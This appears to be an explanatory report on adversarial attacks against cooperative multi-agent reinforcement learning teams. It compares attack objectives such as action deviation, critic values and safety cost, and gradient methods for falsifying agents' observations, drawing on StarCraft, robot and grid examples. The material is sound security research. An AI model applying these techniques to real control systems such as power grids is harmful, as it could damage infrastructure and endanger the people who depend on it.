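# Adversarial attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning and the choice of attack objective

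## What is a cooperative team of learning agents, and what can an attacker change in it?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called *agents*, learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. Each agent has its own inputs, possible actions and learned rule for choosing among them. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) lists traffic lights, self-driving cars and mobile-phone base stations among its applications.

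An adversarial attack on such a team is deliberate interference, often small enough to escape notice, that makes the team perform worse. Feeding false sensor readings to just one agent may be enough. The attacker needs an *attack objective*, the quantity that the attack is optimised to increase or decrease. This might be the distance between the action an agent takes under attack and the one it would have taken otherwise, the reward the team loses, or physical damage such as a voltage outside its limits. An attack can score high on one of these and low on another, so the choice matters both to attackers and to engineers who test a system before using it.

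### A small grid as an example

Suppose four generators feed a small grid and a separate agent controls each one. Together, the agents must keep the voltage near its nominal value at every point in the grid while customers switch loads on and off. The *state* is the full description of the grid at one moment: all voltages, all loads and the output of every generator. Each agent receives only part of the state, its *observation*, such as the voltage at its generator's terminals and that generator's output. Its *action* is to raise, lower or hold the generator's reactive power, the component of electrical output that engineers use to control voltage. Its *policy* is the learned rule, in practice a neural network, that turns observations into an action.

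Once all four agents have acted, the environment returns a single number, the *team reward*. For the grid, it could be minus the sum of all voltage deviations, so that zero is the best possible score. Because all agents get the same number, they have a reason to coordinate. However, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) explain in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to tell from this reward which agent contributed most to the outcome.

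During training the agents learn to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counting less:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, r_{t+i}$$

Here $r_{t+i}$ is the reward $i$ steps from now, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 100 steps away is still weighted at about 37 per cent. An attacker may therefore lower this sum more with a small push that starts a long voltage decline than with a deep dip that the generators correct at the next step.

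### The formal model

Most of the literature describes such a team as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own information, and "partially observable" that this information is less than the full state. Notation varies a little between authors, but the object is a tuple

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

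with these parts:

- $I$ is the set of agents, the four generators.
- $S$ is the set of states.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ takes the grid from state $s$ to state $s'$. It covers the physics and the unpredictable customers alike.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the team reward.
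- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations.
- $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines a policy in this model as a mapping $\pi_i(h_i) = a_i$ from the agent's history $h_i$, everything it has observed and done so far, to its next action. In the grid, an agent that reads 96 per cent of nominal voltage needs earlier readings to tell whether the voltage is falling or recovering. Many systems use only the latest observation, although Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than those that use the history. Keeping a history has a drawback under attack, because a false reading can stay in it and affect the agent's later actions.

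The score of the whole team is the expected discounted return from the start of an episode,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ stands for all the agents' policies together. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, grade attacks on this scale: they compare the value that the intact team reaches with the value it reaches when one agent follows a hostile policy.

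Nobody computes the best joint policy for a realistic Dec-POMDP. The computation would grow polynomially with the size of the problem if every agent could observe the full state, but when each agent has only its own partial observations, the worst case is, in Amato's summary, essentially doubly exponential. Deployed teams therefore use neural networks that approximate good behaviour in the situations covered in training, and an attacker can look for inputs where the approximation is poor.

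### Training together, acting apart

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *centralised training with decentralised execution* as the dominant approach to cooperative problems. Training takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm may use the full state of the grid, the actions of all four generators and even the other agents' networks. After deployment, each generator has only its own observations and any messages the design allows.

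One family of methods uses this extra information through a *critic*, a learned function $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that predicts future reward from the state and the agents' actions. At each training step, the agents act and the team receives a reward. The algorithm adds the critic's prediction for the next step to that reward, compares the sum with the critic's previous prediction, and uses the difference to correct the critic. It then adjusts each policy to make actions with high predicted reward more likely. MAPPO, a widely used method of this type, also limits how much a policy can change in one update. Engineers drop the critic at deployment because no generator could supply its inputs.

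An attacker who obtains or retrains a critic can use it to estimate how much damage each action would do. However, as Amato stresses, a critic evaluates the team's current policies. Its estimates for actions that well-trained agents almost never take are therefore based on little or no data. Lin and colleagues raise the same objection to QMIX's value networks, which they found did not reliably predict the team's reward once an agent misbehaves.

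QMIX belongs to a second family, in which each agent keeps a value function of its own. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, give agent $i$ a network $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ that scores its possible actions from its own history. A further *mixing network* combines the scores of the chosen actions into one team value $Q_{tot}$, and training fits $Q_{tot}$ to the rewards that the team receives. The mixing network must obey one condition:

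$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

In words, a higher score for one agent's action can never lower the team value. Non-negative weights in the mixing network enforce this. The weights depend on the full state, so a generator's score may count heavily in one situation and hardly at all in another. The condition makes decentralised execution possible because when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, the team picks the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. The agents therefore don't need the mixing network after training, just as they don't need the critic.

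An older method, value decomposition networks, adds the agents' scores. Rashid and colleagues use a two-step game to show what this sum cannot represent. The first agent chooses which of two games the team plays. One always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of two separate scores fits the second game. The additive method valued that game's best outcome at 6.51, so its agents chose the guaranteed 7, whereas QMIX could represent the 8.

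QMIX is limited too, because it cannot exactly represent situations where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Suppose exactly one of two neighbouring generators should raise its output. Raising is right for the first if the second holds and wrong if the second raises, so no fixed ranking of the first generator's actions is right in both cases. Such dependence is common in physical systems, and an attack that evaluates each agent's action separately will also fail to account for it.

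### Where an attacker can act

A *threat model* states what the attacker can access, what it knows and how much it may change. An agent whose observations, messages or actions the attacker can alter is a *compromised agent* (many papers call it the "victim"). The others are *benign agents*, though the compromised agent's actions may still harm them. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on trained systems, sorts the points of entry into five "attack vectors".

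Attacks that falsify an agent's observations are the most studied. On the grid, the attacker adds an error to one generator's voltage reading. The generator's policy still works as designed but on wrong data, and the physical state doesn't change until the agent acts. An attacker can also replace the agent's action by sending the generator's actuator a different command. For a given agent, falsifying observations can do no more than full control of its actions, because the attacker can only cause actions that the agent's own policy produces for some permitted input. Kazari and Dán study the stronger attacker, who fully controls one agent while its teammates don't know which agent it is or what the attacker wants.

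When agents exchange messages, an attacker on the network can also intercept and alter messages or send new ones. Standen and colleagues expect altered messages to be harder to defend against because they come from a trusted sender. They also point out that learned messages often mean nothing to a human reader. An attacker may therefore not need the usual precaution of keeping changes small so that an operator won't notice them.

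In the fifth vector, the attacker takes part in the shared environment legitimately, without any intrusion, and steers it into states that the team handles badly. On the grid, the attacker could own a large battery and charge and discharge it at chosen moments. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained added agents that neither fought nor helped the team under attack. In small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, a standard test bed for cooperative agents, they report reductions in the team's winning rate of 87 to 96 per cent on four maps. In two simulated driving scenarios, the reductions were 80 and 40 per cent. The attack requires an environment in which outsiders may place agents, such as a public road. A utility's control network should not allow this.

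Attackers can also interfere during training, by corrupting the rewards, observations or actions from which the agents learn, so that the finished policy serves the attacker. These are called training-time or poisoning attacks. The rest of this report covers only attacks on teams that have finished training.

### What the attacker knows and may spend

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the policy's architecture and weights. A *black-box* attacker has neither, but black-box attackers vary widely in what else they know. Some can use the training environment to train a substitute policy from scratch. Others record pairs of observations and actions and train a substitute to imitate the policy. Both then rely on *transferability*, the tendency of a perturbation that fools one network to fool another with the same task. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025),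 most existing attacks on reinforcement learning need white-box access or rules specific to one environment, which limits their practical use.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how little an attacker needs to know. Their attacker can read and alter observations but never learns which actions the agents take, so it cannot imitate them. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then searches for perturbations that make the prediction fail, on the theory that agents cannot coordinate when their views of the environment are inconsistent. In several of the 22 tasks, this attack matched or beat the imitation attack, and observations from as few as 1,000 steps could suffice. Keeping a policy's weights secret therefore protects a team less than it may appear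 to.

The *perturbation budget* limits how far the attacker may change an observation. It is usually a bound $\epsilon$ on the largest change to any single number, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the vector of changes. With $\epsilon$ at 1 per cent of nominal voltage, a true reading of 97 per cent can become anything from 96 to 98. Sometimes the budget instead limits the sum of the absolute changes or their Euclidean length, and budgets measured in different ways are not directly comparable. For an observation with 96 entries, the size Lin and colleagues used, a bound of 0.1 on each entry allows a total change of 9.6 and a Euclidean length of about 0.98.

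Attackers also have limits on how many agents they can reach and how often they can attack. Lin and colleagues allow a single compromised agent, fixed in advance, because an intruder in a distributed system may well gain access to one node but not all of them. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) restrict their attacker to the messages that one agent receives. They measure the number of altered messages, the number of attacked time steps and the size of each change, since increasing any of these makes detection more likely.

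The plain Dec-POMDP cannot represent these attacks, because all its agents share the same reward and an attacker does not. The survey by Standen and colleagues therefore extends a related model in which each agent can have its own reward. For every agent, the extension adds a function that alters its observation, a maximum size for the alteration, a rule for which entries it may change and a rule for when it applies.

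### How an attacker finds a small, harmful change

Random noise within the budget is a weak attack, because most small errors leave the chosen action as it was. With white-box access the attacker can compute a better one from the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which each input number must move to change the network's output fastest. The attacker first picks a loss $J$ that grows as the attack succeeds. In the simplest case it grows as the agent's normal action $y$ becomes less probable. *Projected gradient descent*, the standard procedure, then starts from the true observation $x_0 = x$ and repeats

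$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big)\big\}.$$

Each round moves every entry of the observation up or down by a small step $\alpha$, whichever increases the loss, and clipping pulls back any entry that is more than $\epsilon$ from its true value. If a slightly higher voltage reading makes "raise" less likely, the step increases the reading. Andam and colleagues use ten rounds with $\alpha = \epsilon/10$, so an entry that moves the same way every time ends at its limit. The older fast gradient sign method takes one large step instead, which works well only where the network responds almost linearly. With a different loss, the same procedure can push the agent towards a *target action* that the attacker chooses.

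### From single agents to teams

Attacks of this kind came to reinforcement learning from image recognition. In 2017 Huang, Papernot and co-workers showed that using the fast gradient sign method to alter a single trained agent's observation at every time step could degrade its performance. Later studies did similar damage while altering far fewer steps. In 2019 Gleave and co-workers attacked an agent through its opponent instead of altering its observations. In two-player contests between simulated robots, they held one player's policy fixed and trained the other to minimise the fixed player's reward. The opponent learned to win by exploiting the fixed player's weaknesses. In 2020 Lin and colleagues attacked one member of a StarCraft II team, in what was to their knowledge the first study of attacks on cooperative agents.

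For some time, there was little research on teams. The 2023 preprint of the survey by Standen and colleagues started from 350 papers and kept 57, most of them about single agents. Only two dealt with altered messages between agents. The preprint cites 27 works for attacks aimed at reward, 15 for attacks that only try to change an agent's behaviour, four for attacks that steer an agent towards a chosen state and three for attacks that force a chosen action. The journal version, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025), attributes the difficulty of the multi-agent case to effects that spread across time and between agents.

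By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted, and Gross and colleagues criticized the opposite neglect. They write that work on testing cooperative teams has largely concentrated on perturbed observations and actions, and has paid less attention to teams that fail to coordinate without an attacker. Standen and colleagues listed how damage spreads from one agent to the rest as an open problem. They suspected that an attack on a single agent could cascade through the whole system, and called for ways to measure this.

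## What can an attack on one agent be told to maximise?

Projected gradient descent works with any loss, so an attacker first has to decide what the loss should measure. The narrowest choice is whether the compromised agent takes a wrong action. Wider choices are the value of that action to the team, the reward over a whole episode, violations of safety limits and the number of agents misled.

### Objectives for a single action

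The simplest attack lowers the score of the agent's normal best action, $a^*$, and leaves open what the agent does instead. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested StarCraft II teams this way, with one step of the fast gradient sign method:

$$\hat{o}_i = o_i - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{o_i} Q_i(o_i, a^*)\big)$$

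The attacker needs the weights of the agent's network, or a good substitute, but no knowledge of the task. On the map 2s3z, where each side has two units called Stalkers and three called Zealots, a budget of 0.05 per entry reduced the win rate of a QMIX team from 97 to 9 per cent. A MAPPO team still won 66 per cent of its 32 games. All wrong actions count the same under this objective. On the grid, a generator that should raise its output might hold it steady instead, which does little harm, or lower it, which could start a voltage decline.

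When actions are continuous, such as an amount of reactive power, almost any perturbation changes the action a little. The attacker can then maximise the action deviation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big\|\pi_i(o_i + \delta) - \pi_i(o_i)\big\|_2^2$$

For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual substitute for this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The attacker again needs only the agent's weights. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so its gradient there is also zero and the attacker has to start the search from a slightly randomised observation.

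Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, extend this objective from single agents to teams and prove that, for bounded rewards,

$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)| \le C \cdot \max_{\hat{s}} \sqrt{D(s, \hat{s})}.$$

Here $D$ is the sum of all the agents' KL divergences, and $C$ depends on the largest possible reward, the number of agents and the discount factor. They take this as support for maximising deviation. However, the inequality only gives an upper bound on the damage, so a large deviation may still do little harm.

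To choose among wrong actions, an attacker can use the values that the team learned in training. Against QMIX, the attacker can pick the action that the agent's own network scores lowest:

$$a_i^{\mathrm{local}} = \arg\min_{a} Q_i(h_i, a)$$

This takes the agent's value network and its history. A wider version passes each score through the mixing network and picks the action with the lowest team value:

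$$a_i^{\mathrm{joint}} = \arg\min_{a} Q_{tot}\big(s;\, Q_1, \dots, Q_i(h_i, a), \dots, Q_N\big)$$

Now the attacker also needs the mixing network, the full state and the other agents' scores. With QMIX, all this extra knowledge gains nothing. Since a higher score for one agent can never lower the team value, the action with the lowest $Q_i$ also has the lowest $Q_{tot}$, apart from ties. The two objectives can differ only when the team has a critic that doesn't have to meet this condition. If that critic and the policy are both differentiable, the attacker can skip the target action and search for the perturbation directly:

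$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} Q\big(s, a_1, \dots, \pi_i(o_i + \delta), \dots, a_N\big)$$

### Objectives for a whole episode

These value estimates all assume that the team goes back to normal after the current step. An attacker who will still be present at the next step can do more damage by planning ahead. Suppose that one false reading reduces the team's reward by 3 units, after which the grid recovers. Another reduces it by only 1 unit if the generators can recover undisturbed, but it leaves the voltage so close to its limit that a second false reading would reduce the reward by 10 more. An attacker guided by the value estimate picks the first option twice and reduces the reward by 6 units in total, whereas starting with the second option would have reduced it by 11.

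Reinforcement learning can find such plans. The attacker trains an adversarial policy $\nu$ for the compromised agent to minimise the discounted team reward:

$$\min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R\big(s_t, \nu(o_{i,t}), \mathbf{a}_{-i,t}\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbf{a}_{-i,t}$ denotes the benign agents' actions. Their policies are fixed after deployment, so the attacker can treat these agents as part of the environment and use ordinary single-agent methods. The attacker doesn't need network weights, but must know the reward and run the team many times, usually in a simulator.

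Guo, Chen and colleagues trained a "traitor" of this kind. It saw only its own observations, and its reward rose when its allies took damage and fell when the enemy did. On 2s3z, neither the QMIX team nor the MAPPO team won any of its 32 games with the traitor. The gradient attack was much weaker against MAPPO, which still won 66 per cent of its games. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, though, because the traitor controlled its own actions while the gradient attack only falsified observations.

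An attacker who can't see the reward can recover an approximate one from recorded behaviour. *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, does this with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the agents' actions. An attacker who can see neither the reward nor the actions has to use a proxy, such as the inconsistency between agents' observations that Andam and colleagues use.

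An attacker can also train a network to generate the perturbations. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one that computes each perturbation from the current observation and the recent history, including earlier perturbations, so that successive perturbations follow one long-run plan. Once trained, the network needs a single pass at each step instead of a gradient search. The attack improved on earlier attacks aimed at reward by only about 3 per cent across video games, simulated robots and simulated football.

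A team can also keep its reward and still break safety limits. Some training methods therefore learn a second critic, $Q_C$, that predicts the safety cost, and an attacker who obtains it can maximise that prediction:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} Q_C\big(s, a_1, \dots, \pi_i(o_i + \delta), \dots, a_N\big)$$

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) includes this objective in its comparison of attacks and assumes the attacker has access to the policies, the critics and the full state. An attacker may need less access than that. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack on a single controller without access to its policy or critic. The attacker uses recorded demonstrations to learn a substitute policy, a model of how the robot moves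 and a score for unsafe observations. The attacker then chains the three to predict how unsafe the next observation will be after a given perturbation, and can differentiate that prediction.

According to the same work, the total cost of an episode can be a misleading measure of such attacks. The total is the rate of violations per step multiplied by the number of steps, so an attack that makes a robot fall over after ten steps can end with a lower total than one that causes occasional violations for a thousand steps.

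### Objectives for the rest of the team

An attacker can also aim at the benign agents. One objective of Liu and colleagues is to choose the compromised agent's action $a'$ so that its teammates behave as differently as possible from how they would have behaved after the normal action $a_i$:

$$\max_{a'} \; D_{KL}\big(p(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s, a_i) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s, a')\big)$$

They sum this quantity over several future steps and train a policy to maximise the total. The attacker must predict the teammates' responses, using either their actual policies or models trained to imitate them. Liu and colleagues suspect that this prediction is the weak point, because the imitation models were trained only on normal play and their errors accumulate from step to step.

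The attacker may instead want to mislead as many agents as possible. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses this objective in a simpler problem. In a *multi-armed bandit*, an agent repeatedly chooses one of $K$ options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average it doesn't know. Several agents share what they observe to find the best arm sooner. Unlike the teams considered so far, these agents are still learning during the attack. The attacker falsifies the rewards some of them see.

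If all agents have the same arms, an attacker can steer them all to a target arm by compromising one agent. Whenever that agent picks another arm, the attacker lowers the reported reward enough that the shared average for that arm falls below the target's. All agents then avoid the arm, so the attacker rarely has to act again. Over $T$ rounds, the agents choose the target almost every time, while the total falsification grows only in proportion to $K \log T$, regardless of the number of agents.

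This fails when agents have different arms. Suppose the attacker wants agent 1 to choose arm 3, but agent 2 has only arms 1 and 2. Agent 2 will keep choosing those two and sending genuine rewards that correct agent 1's estimates. The attacker would have to keep falsifying these rewards, and the total falsification would grow in proportion to $T$. Misleading every agent can require just as much. Suppose agent 1 has arms 1 and 2, agent 2 has arms 2 and 3, arm 1 is the best and arm 3 is the worst. To mislead both, the attacker must drive agent 1 to arm 2 and agent 2 to arm 3, but agent 1 would then keep sending agent 2 evidence in favour of arm 2.

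Zuo and colleagues therefore set a different objective:

$$\max \; \big|\{m : \text{agent } m\text{'s loss grows in proportion to } T\}\big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(T) = o(T)$$

The loss is the reward an agent misses by not choosing its best arm, $C(T)$ is the total falsification, and $o(T)$ means that this total grows more slowly than $T$. Two agents conflict if removing both agents' best arms would leave either of them with no arm to choose. The attacker looks for the largest group without conflicts, and a greedy method finds a conflict-free group with at least 63 per cent as many agents as the largest. The attacker needs to know which arms each agent has and how the arms rank by average reward. An attacker who doesn't know the ranking can learn it first by making the agents try every arm.

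### Choosing a target action

Lin and colleagues were the first to compare several of these objectives on a cooperative team. The agents played 2s3z with QMIX policies, and the attacker could alter one Stalker's observations. The researchers saw two obstacles to a direct gradient attack on team reward. QMIX's estimate of that reward takes a maximum over actions, which has no useful gradient, and an attack that causes many wrong actions need not lower the long-run reward.

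So they split the attack into two steps. The first chooses a target action that would hurt the team, and the second perturbs the Stalker's observation until its network selects that action. For the first step, they trained an adversarial policy with a deep Q-network, a standard method that learns a value for each action. For this training, the attacker only needs to run the game with the team in it. The second step uses gradients and requires the Stalker's weights.

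To test the first step alone, Lin and colleagues let each rule control the Stalker directly for 500 games:

| Rule for the Stalker's action | Average team reward | Team win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random available action | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest joint value (mixing network) | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest value by its own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned worst policy | 9.39 | 0% |

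Random actions account for 84 per cent of the largest reduction in reward and for nearly all the lost games. Lin and colleagues didn't test a team without the Stalker, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from sabotage rather than from losing one useful unit out of five. The two value-based rules differ by about two wins in 500 games, as expected, because they choose the same action except in ties.

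The learned policy reduced the reward by 1.13 points more than the lowest-own-value rule did, but it lowered the win rate only from 1 per cent to zero. In replays of the value-based rules, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight, stayed hidden and was still alive after the rest of its team had lost. Under the learned policy it also hid at first, but when its team was nearly beaten it walked towards the enemy and usually died, occasionally luring teammates along. At least part of the learned behaviour therefore took place after the battle was decided. Lin and colleagues don't report how much of the 1.13 points this late death explains, but in terms of winning, the learned policy is a small improvement at most.

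### Inducing the target action

A target action is useful only if some permitted observation makes the agent choose it. Lin and colleagues first tried the plain fast gradient sign method, which only pushes the agent away from its best action. The team still won 28.7 per cent of its games, far more than when the Stalker acted at random. They then tried an iterated version that raised the score of a target action. This cut the win rate to 7.33 per cent when the target was the action the Stalker itself valued least. The iterated attack was less effective with the learned targets because the Stalker chose them less often.

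They then adapted an older method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the few inputs that matter most. A single input was rarely enough, because a change in, say, the Stalker's health tends to raise or lower the scores of all actions together. The adapted method therefore looks at pairs of inputs. For inputs $p$ and $q$ it computes

$$G = \frac{\partial Q_{\mathrm{target}}}{\partial x_p} + \frac{\partial Q_{\mathrm{target}}}{\partial x_q}, \qquad H = \sum_{a \neq \mathrm{target}} \left(\frac{\partial Q_a}{\partial x_p} + \frac{\partial Q_a}{\partial x_q}\right).$$

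$G$ is the effect of a pair of inputs on the target action's score, and $H$ is the pair's effect on the scores of all the other actions. The method discards pairs for which $G$ and $H$ have the same sign, picks the pair with the largest $-GH$, and moves both inputs by a step $\theta$ in the direction that raises the target's score. It repeats this until the target has the highest score or it reaches the round limit.

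With this second step in place, the ranking of the objectives depended on the step size. The figures are team win rates over 100 games for each setting:

| Step size $\theta$ | Lowest own value | Learned worst policy | Learned, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 83% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adjusted at each time step | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the smallest step, the team still won 83 per cent of its games against the objective that had done the most damage under direct control. The attack could seldom induce the learned targets with such small changes, but it could still induce the locally worst action.

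The last column shows a version of the learned policy that Lin and colleagues designed for this problem. They had noticed that the search tended to fail when the Stalker's network scored the target action far below its normal best action. An attacker doesn't need to succeed at every step, they reasoned, and could concentrate on steps where a harmful action is also easy to induce. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss of the adversarial policy:

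$$L = \sum_{t} \Big[\big(y_t - Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(o_t, a_t)\big)^2 + \lambda\, d_t^2\Big], \qquad y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(o_{t+1}, a)$$

The first term is the usual error of a deep Q-network, where $r_t$ is the attacker's reward. In the second term, $d_t$ is the gap between the scores of the normal best action and the target action, and $\lambda$ sets the gap's weight.

At the smallest step size, the penalty only reduced the share of games won from 83 to 81 per cent. The gap in scores can't be the whole explanation, because the locally worst action has the largest gap at any given observation, yet it was the easiest target to induce. Lin and colleagues don't resolve this.

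The penalty did help a little once the step size could vary, starting small at each time step and increasing after a failed attempt. With the penalty, the attack reduced the team reward by 10.62 points and changed the observation by 8.33 on average, measured as the sum of the absolute changes. Without it, the reduction was 10.54 and the change 9.01. When the same policy controlled the Stalker directly, the reward fell by 10.65, so falsifying observations did nearly as much damage as taking over the unit.

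The observation's 96 entries range from −1 to 1, so a total change of 8.33 equals moving about four of them across their whole range, which a check on plausible sensor values might well detect. An attacker who wants smaller changes has reason to prefer the cruder objective, the locally worst action, because at a fixed step of 0.9 it gave 92 per cent of the best reduction in reward with 24 per cent less change to the observation.

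### Perturbing observations and actions together

Some attackers can alter both what an agent observes and what it does. Guo, Liu and Zhou designed the State-Action Joint Attack (SAJA) for this case. At each time step it first searches for a perturbation of the observations, then feeds the falsified observations to the agents' policies, and finally searches for a further change to the resulting actions. Both searches maximise the same kind of mixed loss:

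$$L = -\alpha\, Q(\hat{s}, \mathbf{a}') + \beta\, \|\mathbf{a}' - \mathbf{a}^{(0)}\|_2$$

The first term rewards a low value from the critic, and the second rewards a large distance from the normal actions $\mathbf{a}^{(0)}$. Guo, Liu and Zhou added the distance because they didn't want to depend on a critic that may be inaccurate. Their default weights are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$.

The tests of SAJA used teams of three or six agents that chase simulated prey. The attack could change each observation entry by up to 0.02 and each action entry by up to 0.05. Compromising one agent cut the most vulnerable team's reward from 194.7 to 184.6, or by 5 per cent. Compromising all three of its agents cut the reward by 9.9 per cent, the largest drop for any undefended team.

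Random noise in both observations and actions lowered the same three-agent team's reward almost as much as SAJA did, to 177.2 against 175.4. Rewards varied by about 90 from episode to episode, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size even over 2,500 episodes. The gap was wider for a six-agent team with three compromised members, whose reward was 304.4 under noise and 296.6 under SAJA.

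The results for undefended teams suggest that SAJA's observation phase was poorly aimed. In all 12 settings, random noise in the observations lowered the reward more than SAJA's gradient search over observations did alone. Guo, Liu and Zhou plotted the action deviation for only one team, and there noise also tended to change the actions more, even though the search's loss gave deviation 99 times the weight of the critic. One possible reason is that the search starts from the true observation, where the deviation term gives it no direction. Another is that SAJA evaluates the critic at the falsified state $\hat{s}$, while the environment responds to the actions in the true state.

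Guo, Liu and Zhou also argue that an attacker loses little by optimising one step at a time. They derive a maximum gap of $2\epsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$ between their attack and the best long-run attack, where $\epsilon_Q$ is the critic's largest error. The derivation drops a term as "higher-order", but that term depends on the damage itself, which is the difference between the team's value with and without the attack. With a perfect critic, the gap would be zero and planning ahead would never help, but the earlier example with 6 and 11 units of damage shows that it can. Guo, Liu and Zhou concede that an optimal attacker might give up immediate damage to lure the agents into a trap.

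### Newer comparisons

Several later experiments compared different objectives under the same conditions. Guo, Liu and Zhou tested the two parts of their loss separately on five teams trained to resist attacks. Deviation alone lowered the reward more than the critic alone in 10 of 15 settings, and the mixture of the two did best in 12. Many of the differences are only two or three points and could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that a critic-based objective is always better.

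Liu and colleagues controlled one agent's actions directly and varied how often the attacker intervened. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks, and they covered 1.61 on average without an attack. When the attacker replaced a quarter of the compromised agent's actions, random actions reduced the average to 1.31, a policy trained to minimise team reward reduced it to 1.10, and one trained to disrupt the teammates reduced it to 1.01. When the attacker replaced every action, the averages were 0.50 for random actions, 0.57 for the reward-minimising policy and 0.49 for the disruptive policy. The objective therefore mattered mainly when the attacker replaced only some of the agent's actions.

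In their second task, two agents had to reach a target landmark without revealing to an opponent which landmark it was. Attacks trained on either objective did less damage than random actions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the opponent, but that can't fully explain the result for the policy trained to minimise team reward. That policy could also have acted randomly, so if it had truly minimised team reward, it would have done at least as much damage as random actions. Either training did not reach the minimum, or the reward it used, which Liu and colleagues had inferred from behaviour, differed from the real one. It is therefore risky to call an attack "worst-case" because of its objective unless it at least does more damage than random actions.

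Zhu and colleagues compared objectives by safety cost. Six agents together controlled two simulated robot hands, and the cost counted the steps in which one finger moved beyond its permitted range. The teams came from four training algorithms designed to respect such limits. With one agent compromised and a budget of 0.06 per entry, the average cost per episode was:

| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Largest deviation | Highest predicted cost | Highest predicted reward |
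|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 95.8 | 82.4 | 96.9 | 89.2 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 37.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 38.0 |

The last column covers an attack that pushes the team towards *higher* reward. This can be harmful because a team trained under safety limits has often given up some reward to stay within them, and an attacker can get it to break those limits by steering it towards that reward.

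Of these four attacks, the one that maximises predicted cost caused the highest cost for three of the algorithms. Its lead over random noise is clear only for MAPPO-Lag. For MACPO the lead is 1.1, while the cost varied by about 30 between episodes. The attack that maximises deviation beat random noise for only one algorithm, and by very little. This result may understate the attack's strength, because the published pseudo-code starts the search at the true observation, where the gradient of the deviation is zero.

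In these experiments, as in Lin and colleagues' work, random interference was hard to beat by a wide margin when only one agent was compromised. The ranking of the other objectives changed with the task, the training algorithm and how often the attacker could act. Against MAPPO-Lag, the attack on predicted cost raised the safety cost from zero to 5.4, and Zhu and colleagues' own method, which also anticipates how benign agents respond, raised it to 8.3. In both cases the team reward was slightly higher than without an attack, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have had no warning.

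## Why does the largest deviation of one agent not do the most harm?

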